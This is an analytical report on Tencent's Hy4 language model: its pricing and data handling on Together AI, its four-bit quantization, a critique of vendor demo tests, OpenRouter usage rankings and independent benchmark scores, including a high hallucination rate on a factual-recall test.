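Together AI charges $0.834 per million input tokens, $2.501 per million output tokens and $0.042 per million tokens of repeated input. These prices match Tencent's regular prices to the tenth of a cent. The context limit is the full 1,048,576 tokens. The service accepts text and images, supports tool calls, and can return answers in a fixed structure that other software can read. Hy4 can also process video, but Together AI doesn't list video as an input, so a customer would probably have to send a clip as separate frames.

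Tencent is cheaper for now because of its half-price offer. A customer who chooses Together AI over Tencent pays double until the end of 2026, and nothing extra after that if neither company changes its prices. The offer seems to extend to resellers. Vercel, a web hosting company that also passes requests on to model providers, lists a Tencent Cloud model with a release date of November 3 at $0.42 for input, $1.25 for output and $0.02 for repeated input. These prices are half of Hy4's regular ones, and the date is one day before the launch in China, so the model is almost certainly Hy4. Another intermediary offers Together AI's copy at Together AI's own price, according to LLM Gateway's *Together AI API*.

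Hy4 also competes with other models on the same service. The table lists prices per million tokens, including an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token.

| Model on Together AI | Input | Output | Average | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | NVFP4 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 | FP4 |
| Hy4 | $0.834 | $2.501 | $1.25 | NVFP4 |
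| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.53 | FP8 |

The DeepSeek model costs less than half as much as Hy4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked above Hy4 on the Vals Index, and the October version scored only 0.07 points below Hy4 in Tencent's own finance test. Image input may not be a reason to choose Hy4 either, because LLM Gateway lists the DeepSeek model as able to read images too. Together AI's own entry for that model doesn't mention images, so it is worth testing with an image before relying on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro does accept images but costs more than three times as much as Hy4.

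The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Hy4 is known for long reasoning, and a rival model that reaches the same answer in half as many tokens could cost less even if its listed price is higher.

### Where a customer's data goes

Together AI's *Privacy and security* states that requests to another developer's model stay on Together AI's own machines, where the developer can't access them. It gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which Together AI hosts in North America. A law firm that doesn't want to send contracts to Tencent can therefore still use Hy4, though it has to trust Together AI with them.

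"Passthrough" models, which Together AI sells but another company runs, are an exception. Hy4 is probably not one of them, because Together AI lists a number format for it, which suggests that it runs its own copy. A customer can check by turning on zero data retention for their organization, a setting under which Together AI doesn't keep prompts or answers, and sending Hy4 a single request. Together AI blocks passthrough models when this setting is on, so a request to one fails with a 403 error and the code `third_party_data_sharing_blocked`. If Hy4 answers, Together AI is not forwarding the request to another company.

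Together AI's documents are inconsistent about whether that setting is on by default. According to *Privacy and security*, the company stores prompts and answers by default and may use them to improve its products. The model catalogue lists zero data retention as the default for new organizations. Together AI probably changed the default at some point, in which case older customers may still have storage switched on without having chosen it. A separate setting, off by default, controls whether customers' data is used to train models.

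Together AI also lets customers pay 25% more to keep processing in the United States, but only for some of its serverless models. For Hy4, the surcharge would bring the price to about $1.04 for input and $3.13 for output. Customers who need processing in Europe have to reserve dedicated hardware there, which Hy4's licence may or may not permit.

Together AI can switch off its copy of Hy4, although Tencent can't. It scheduled Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a very large model from Alibaba, for removal from its serverless service on November 4 and did not offer it on dedicated hardware on demand either. Together AI told customers to move to a different Qwen model. Because the weights are open, customers can also look for another host, though there may not be many for a model this large.

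Hosts also set their own output limits. For the preview, Vercel allows at most 64,000 output tokens per request, including reasoning, while GMI Cloud defaults to 665,536. A task that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning could finish on GMI Cloud but be cut off on Vercel, and a careless tester might blame the model.

### Whether the served copy matches the original

*Privacy and security* also states that Together AI hosts models at "full precision" and that customers get the version the developer published. This seems to conflict with the company's entry for Hy4, which gives the number format as NVFP4.

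NVFP4 is a four-bit format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell chips. It has only two values from 1 up to but not including 2 (1 and 1.5), while FP8 has eight. Each group of 16 weights shares a scale factor, which brings the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. If Together AI stores all of Hy4 this way, the weights take roughly 430 GB, compared with 1.54 TB in BF16.

Some developers first publish their models in four bits, and for those "full precision" could be accurate. Tencent published Hy4 in BF16 and FP8, as far as the reports on the release show, so somebody probably converted it to four bits afterwards. Compressed formats are normal for Together AI. *Available models*, an earlier Together AI price list, gives a number format for 13 chat models, of which eight are in four bits, five are in eight, and none is in sixteen. The entry for Hy4 is better evidence than the general promise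 of full precision, and a customer should assume that Together AI's Hy4 is a compressed copy.

The compression probably reduces accuracy only slightly. Red Hat (2026) converted models with 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters into NVFP4 and found accuracy close to the original, particularly for the larger ones. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the format because it sells the chips that make it fast, reports that the four-bit version of its own Nemotron 3 Ultra matches the BF16 version on nearly every benchmark. Neither company tested Hy4, but Red Hat's results are encouraging because Hy4 is larger than most of the models it converted.

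A customer could compare the two copies by sending the same questions to Together AI and to Tencent. If both copies answer about 80% correctly, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes roughly 13,000 questions per copy when each gets its own set. Using the same questions for both reduces the number, because most questions will be easy or hard for both copies. Ruling out a drop of ten points takes only about 130 questions per copy.

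### Rebuilding a chart

In the first of its two tests, Together AI gave Hy4 a picture of a chart and had it extract the data and then rebuild the chart. The company's summary of the test mentions one chart and gives no score and no results from other models.

The model has to read the title, axis labels and legend, match each color or line style to a series, estimate the values, and write code that redraws the chart. This is much easier when the numbers are printed next to the bars, because the model can copy them instead of judging heights against the axis. On a chart where 400 pixels represent 500 units, misjudging a height by four pixels changes the value by five units.

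A rebuilt chart can also look right when the data is wrong. Suppose three bars have true values of 120, 80 and 45 on an axis that runs to 150, and the model reads 118, 80 and 54. The new chart has the same colors, labels and order of bars. Few people would notice the first error, and it hardly matters, but the third value is 20% too high, perhaps because the model swapped two digits, and that could ruin an analysis.

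A better test would therefore compare numbers instead of pictures. The tester could draw several hundred charts from tables with known values, including bars with and without printed numbers, crowded line charts, stacked areas and logarithmic axes. Benchmarks of chart reading often count a value as correct if it is within 5% of the truth. By that rule, the model in the example gets two of the three values right. Its average error is only 2.4% of the axis, but that average hides the one bad value, so both results are worth reporting. The tester would also need to count separately any values the model leaves out, invents or assigns to the wrong series.

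The test should also include charts from real reports, since they have the poor scans, overlapping labels and decorations that generated charts lack. For these charts, the tester needs the original data or a careful human reading.

### A browser game from one prompt

In the second test, Together AI had Hy4 write a browser game from a single prompt. Tencent says in the preview's model card that the model turns one prompt into a playable prototype, so the developer expected it to do well at this kind of task.

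"One prompt" can mean that the model writes the whole game in one reply, or that it works as an agent for an hour, creating files, running them and fixing its mistakes without further help from the user. A single reply of 30,000 tokens, including reasoning, would cost about 7.5 cents at Together AI's price. An agent costs more, as a test of the Hy4 preview shows.

Roan Weigert, who handles developer relations at GMI Cloud, gave the preview two tasks on the day of its release and described them in *Hy4: Two Games, 185 Steps, and 51 Tests It Wrote Itself* (2026). The first was to build a 1990s-style platform game with crates to break, checkpoints and a spin attack. In 116 steps, the preview produced three files, including 1,634 lines of game code, and generated all the graphics and sound in code. The second task, which took 69 steps, was to build a 3D character that could walk, run and jump,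 not a complete game as the title suggests. Weigert reports that both worked in the first version.

GMI Cloud also sells access to models, so its test has the same conflict of interest as Together AI's. But readers can use the token counts Weigert published to work out what the same jobs would cost at Together AI's prices for the final Hy4.

| Tokens | Platform game | Cost | 3D character | Cost |
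|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 193,793 | $0.16 | 167,511 | $0.14 |
| Repeated input | 10,664,768 | $0.45 | 5,678,848 | $0.24 |
| Reasoning | 73,349 | $0.18 | 60,246 | $0.15 |
| Other output | 53,328 | $0.13 | 36,531 | $0.09 |
| All, before rounding | | $0.93 | | $0.62 |

At these prices, repeated input is the largest cost. Reasoning makes up 60% of the generated tokens but only about a fifth of the cost of the platform game and a quarter of the cost of the character, although Weigert writes that it accounts for most of the bill. If the repeated input were charged at the full input price, the platform game would cost more than $9, so a developer who builds agents should look at the price of repeated input first.

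The 51 tests in the title are for the 3D character. The preview wrote them without being asked, and all 51 passed when Weigert ran them. Some check things that could easily go wrong, such as whether the standing foot stays on the ground while the character runs. Others only compare the program with itself, such as one confirming that the character jumps 1.25 meters high, the height the model had put in its own settings. If the model misinterpreted the request, its tests may well repeat the mistake. Weigert also found the character visually rough, which no test of this kind would detect.

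The preview couldn't see the graphics it produced. The final Hy4 can, so an agent using it could take a screenshot of the game, notice that the player is standing inside a wall, and fix the error. Together AI tested image reading and programming separately. A test that compares Hy4's programming with and without screenshots would show whether reading images helps.

### What one success is worth

Even if both of Together AI's tests went perfectly, one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. A model that writes a working game only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try. Twenty successes in a row would be much more informative, since a model would need a success rate of about 86% to have even a 5% chance of that.

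Choosing which results to publish makes the problem worse. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and a company tries five prompts, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one good game to show. There is no sign that Together AI did this, but a company that sells access to a model has little reason to publish a failure. The tests are best understood as demonstrations of the kind of request potential customers can send, and a customer with similar charts can copy the idea.

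A stronger test for games would use perhaps 200 prompts, each with a list of required features written in advance. A program could open each game in a browser, record errors, press the keys and check whether the score changes or the player can lose. People who don't know which model wrote a game would then judge whether it follows the request and is fun. With 200 games and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish Hy4 from a clearly better or worse model but not from one of similar quality.

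Tokens for 200 games would cost about $15, at 30,000 output tokens per game. Reading 500 charts would cost about $7, assuming 2,000 input and 5,000 output tokens per chart. Most of the expense would be the time people spend writing the requirements and playing the games. Running the same set on Kimi K3.1 Pro and the DeepSeek model would add the missing comparison.

### Benchmarks for charts and games

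For games, Tencent does report benchmark gains over the preview, 19.1% on GameDev and 9.8% on GameLogic, but it doesn't give the underlying scores. The gains are probably relative, because in the same announcement Tencent describes an improvement on a finance benchmark as 12.03 "percentage points".

The results may also be weak evidence about browser games. Tencent worked with professional developers from its games division to improve Hy4's game development, and it emphasizes work with Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot, which are large programs for building commercial games. A small browser game usually needs none of them because it consists of a web page and some JavaScript. Weigert's platform game used no engine.

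Only the preview has an outside result closer to Together AI's test. It scored 77.5% on Vibe Code Bench v1.1, according to Vals AI figures displayed on OpenRouter. That benchmark has models build web applications from written descriptions and tests whether the applications work. The final Hy4 is probably at least as good, given its higher overall score on the Vals Index. But web applications are mostly forms, accounts and databases, while a game also needs timing, physics and a sensible level of difficulty.

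The evidence on charts is thinner. Tencent lists complex chart analysis among Hy4's new abilities but gives no score for it, and the preview can't serve as a baseline because it couldn't read images. A company that wants to use Hy4 to extract figures from charts should first test it on a few dozen of its own charts for which it already has the data.

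## Developer uptake from November 20 to early December

By early December, Tencent had announced very large usage figures for the Hy4 series, and OpenRouter's weekly rankings showed each model's share of traffic on that platform. Neither source covers people who downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines. The two sources also overlap, because Tencent and OpenRouter may both count the same tokens when OpenRouter passes a request to Tencent's cloud. Requests that go to Together AI's copy never reach Tencent.

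### Tencent's own services

On November 5, the day after the launch and fifteen days before anyone could download the weights, Tencent announced that it had expanded its capacity for running Hy4 tenfold. Many WorkBuddy users had reached their usage limits on the first day, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026). Tencent also raised the free allowances. The expansion suggests that Tencent had underestimated demand. The size of that demand is hard to judge because the company gave neither the original capacity nor the number of users, and some users probably came because the model was free.

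Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, November 16, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿* (2026). On December 2, Tencent announced that the Hy4 series had passed 100 trillion tokens in a single day for the first time. The company didn't say how much of that total came from flash and how much from the flagship Hy4. Flash probably accounts for most of it, since a task on the company's internal WorkIndex test costs about one-twentieth as much with flash as with Hy4.

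For comparison, OpenRouter processed about 36 trillion tokens a day across all its models in the last full week of November. Tencent's total is nearly three times that, but it doesn't measure the number of users or finished tasks, since an agent that resends its context at every step can use ten million tokens on one job. The total may also include tokens from apps such as Yuanbao, whose users did not necessarily choose Hy4 over another model.

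### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by the tokens that pass through the platform. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out that this leaves out developers' own services, other clouds, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. A company that switches from using Hy4 through OpenRouter to running the downloaded weights itself would therefore lower Hy4's token count.

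Hy4 ranked fourth in the week of its launch with 12.8 trillion tokens, according to 宋 (2026), in *210万亿Token！全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, a report in the business daily 每日经济新闻. It rose to second the following week with 18.1 trillion, as DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* reports. The weekly total grew 41% because the first week included only five days of Hy4, while the daily average stayed at about 2.6 trillion tokens. Some of the traffic probably came from users of the preview, which had ranked fifth just before the launch and dropped out of the top twenty within two weeks.

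Reports on the next two weeks don't mention the flagship, but their combined totals for the Chinese models in the top nine set an upper limit on its volume. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) gives a total of 111.16 trillion tokens for six Chinese models for November 16–22. The article lists volumes for five of them, which add up to 107.09 trillion, so the sixth had 4.07 trillion. The flagship was either that model or ranked too low to make the list, so it had at most 4.07 trillion.

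*是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026) gives the figures for November 23–29. The same subtraction leaves 9.47 trillion tokens for what are almost certainly two unnamed Chinese models. Each must have had at least the ninth-placed model's 4.37 trillion, so neither can have had more than 5.1 trillion. The same limits apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose volume these reports also don't list.

| Week in November | Hy4, trillion tokens | Hy4 flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
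|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 12.8 | not yet launched | 4.37 |
| 9–15 | 18.1 | not yet launched | 3.47 |
| 16–22 | at most 4.07 | 10.2 | at most 4.07 |
| 23–29 | at most 5.1 | 26.6 | at most 5.1 |

Hy4's traffic on OpenRouter fell by more than three quarters in the week Tencent published the weights. Downloads are unlikely to be the main reason, because the weights were available for only the last three days of that week and few customers own a machine that can hold them. Flash is a better explanation, since it launched that Monday at a much lower price. But the two models together processed at most 14.3 trillion tokens that week, less than Hy4 alone the week before. Flash reasons more briefly, so the same work may take fewer tokens, and some users probably moved to other companies' models.

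Flash then grew from 10.2 to 26.6 trillion in the last week, an increase of 161%. 宋 gives the increase as 47%, which is how much flash's 26.6 trillion exceeds the flagship's 18.1 trillion two weeks earlier, so the newspaper may have mixed up the two models.

Token counts also favor cheap models over expensive ones. 刘 reports OpenRouter's figures for spending on writing code, which makes up 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1% of the money in that category, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 took 5.2%, although it processed 65 trillion tokens across all tasks that week, at least sixteen times as many as Kimi. The article doesn't name two other Chinese models that made the top ten by spending. If Hy4 is one of them, it is doing better with paying programmers than its token count suggests.

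### Other hosts and coding tools

Together AI is the only outside company with a known start date for hosting the final weights. Vercel's listing leads to Tencent's own copy, and GMI Cloud's published test used the preview. Other companies may well have added Hy4 after November 20 without press coverage. Much of the practical benefit of open weights depends on having a wider choice of hosts, but customers who leave Together AI must use Tencent or rent hardware unless they find another host.

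Tencent's own coding tool, CodeBuddy, had Hy4 from the launch. The best outside figure is for flash on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Flash processed 125 trillion tokens there for 164,800 separate users from November 16 to 30, according to 杨 (2026), in *混元：Hy4 系列模型单日 Tokens 调用量首次突破 100 万亿*. That is more than three times flash's volume on OpenRouter over almost the same period, so most of OpenCode's flash traffic must not have gone through OpenRouter.

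The average OpenCode user went through about 760 million tokens in those two weeks, enough for nearly 70 jobs like the platform game in GMI Cloud's test, which took about 11 million. A few very heavy users may account for much of the total, and most of the tokens are probably repeated input. Tencent presents the figure as evidence of growing use by developers outside China. It shows that many programmers were willing to try a cheap Tencent model, but the announcement includes no OpenCode figure for the flagship.

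A tool that lets users pick any model on OpenRouter doesn't need special support for Hy4. The largest apps on the platform in the week to November 8 were Hermes Agent, with 12.4 trillion tokens, and Claude Code, with 10 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜*. Neither total is broken down by model, so Hy4's share is unknown.

### Downloads and modified copies

There seems to be no public count of the models other developers have made from the flagship, and no dated count of its downloads. The closest thing is Hugging Face's list of trending models, which flash topped on November 20 with a score of 316, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026). Haru-4B, a small audio model, was second with 309. A trending score reflects recent attention and is not a download count. The article appeared a few hours before TechNode's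 report on the flagship's weights, so it is too early to show how developers received them.

A download count would be hard to interpret even if someone had recorded it. An automated system that fetches the files every time it starts can add many downloads for a single user, while a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one download. Hugging Face's count would also miss anyone who got the files from another site.

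Counting modified copies has a similar problem. Hugging Face links a fine-tuned or compressed model to the original when the developer publishes it there and names the model it started from. A bank that fine-tunes Hy4 on its own documents has no reason to publish the result. Together AI's four-bit version is probably the most heavily used modified copy outside Tencent, but it wouldn't be counted unless the company uploaded it.

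凤凰网 reports that Tencent has published compressed weights in the GGUF format for the "Hy4 series", along with the code to run them. That may include the flagship, but the phrase could also refer only to the compressed preview and flash versions that Tencent had already released. Anyone who wants to run the flagship on a smaller machine can check for a file that names the final Hy4.

### Reports from people who used the final model

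In the flagship's first two weeks, no named developer seems to have published a test of the downloaded model that describes the task and the machine. Cost is an obvious reason, since a programmer who only wants to know whether Hy4 can fix a bug can try it on a hosted service for a few cents.

The most specific complaint from users is still about slowness, which one user raised in the model team's Reddit session on November 21. That user may have been using the hosted model, because the weights had been out for only a day. The behavior comes from training, so anyone who runs the weights should expect it too, though the wait could be shorter or longer depending on their hardware.

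The most detailed account of the final model is 智东西's pre-launch test, which did not use the downloaded weights. Only people who run the weights can find out, for example, how much memory the image encoder takes in practice, whether DFly2 makes output faster than the preview's drafter did, and how well the model works near the end of its million-token window.

### Independent rankings

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Raschka. Hy4's published scores date from early November, when Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on version 5 of its Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, DoNews reports. Among Chinese models with open weights or, like Hy4, promised ones, only Kimi scored higher. The Progress Index may combine different tests, so the November scores don't show where Hy4 stood in December.

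Kimi's 11-point lead is large, but Kimi is also a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active per token. Hy4 has just over a quarter as many total parameters and just under half as many active ones. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost per task in its tests at $1.98 for Kimi and about $0.78 for Hy4. If the Hy4 figure reflects Tencent's half-price offer, the same task would cost about $1.56 at regular prices, making Hy4 about 21% cheaper than Kimi instead of 61%. For many buyers, that saving would not make up for the lower score.

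On the Vals Index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi are ahead of Hy4. TechNode, citing Tencent's materials, reports that Hy4 ranked 13th overall on Agent Arena and first among open-weight models. Hy4 is first, second or fourth among open-weight models depending on which of the three rankings is used, and Tencent publicized the two where it did best. A developer with a particular job in mind will learn more from trying Hy4, Kimi and the cheaper DeepSeek model on twenty examples of that job than from averaging the three rankings.

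Artificial Analysis also found a weakness that Tencent's figures don't show. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Hy4 answered 50% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 89%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 89% of the remaining questions instead of admitting that it didn't know. Hy4 was therefore wrong on about 45% of all the questions and admitted not knowing on only about 5%.

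This doesn't contradict Tencent's much lower rate of 7.2%. That figure comes from different questions and possibly from tests that allowed searching, while AA-Omniscience tests recall. The AA-Omniscience result matters most to people who run Hy4 on a closed network. Without a search tool or a set of reliable documents, the model will usually guess when it lacks the answer, and users will have trouble telling the guesses from the facts.
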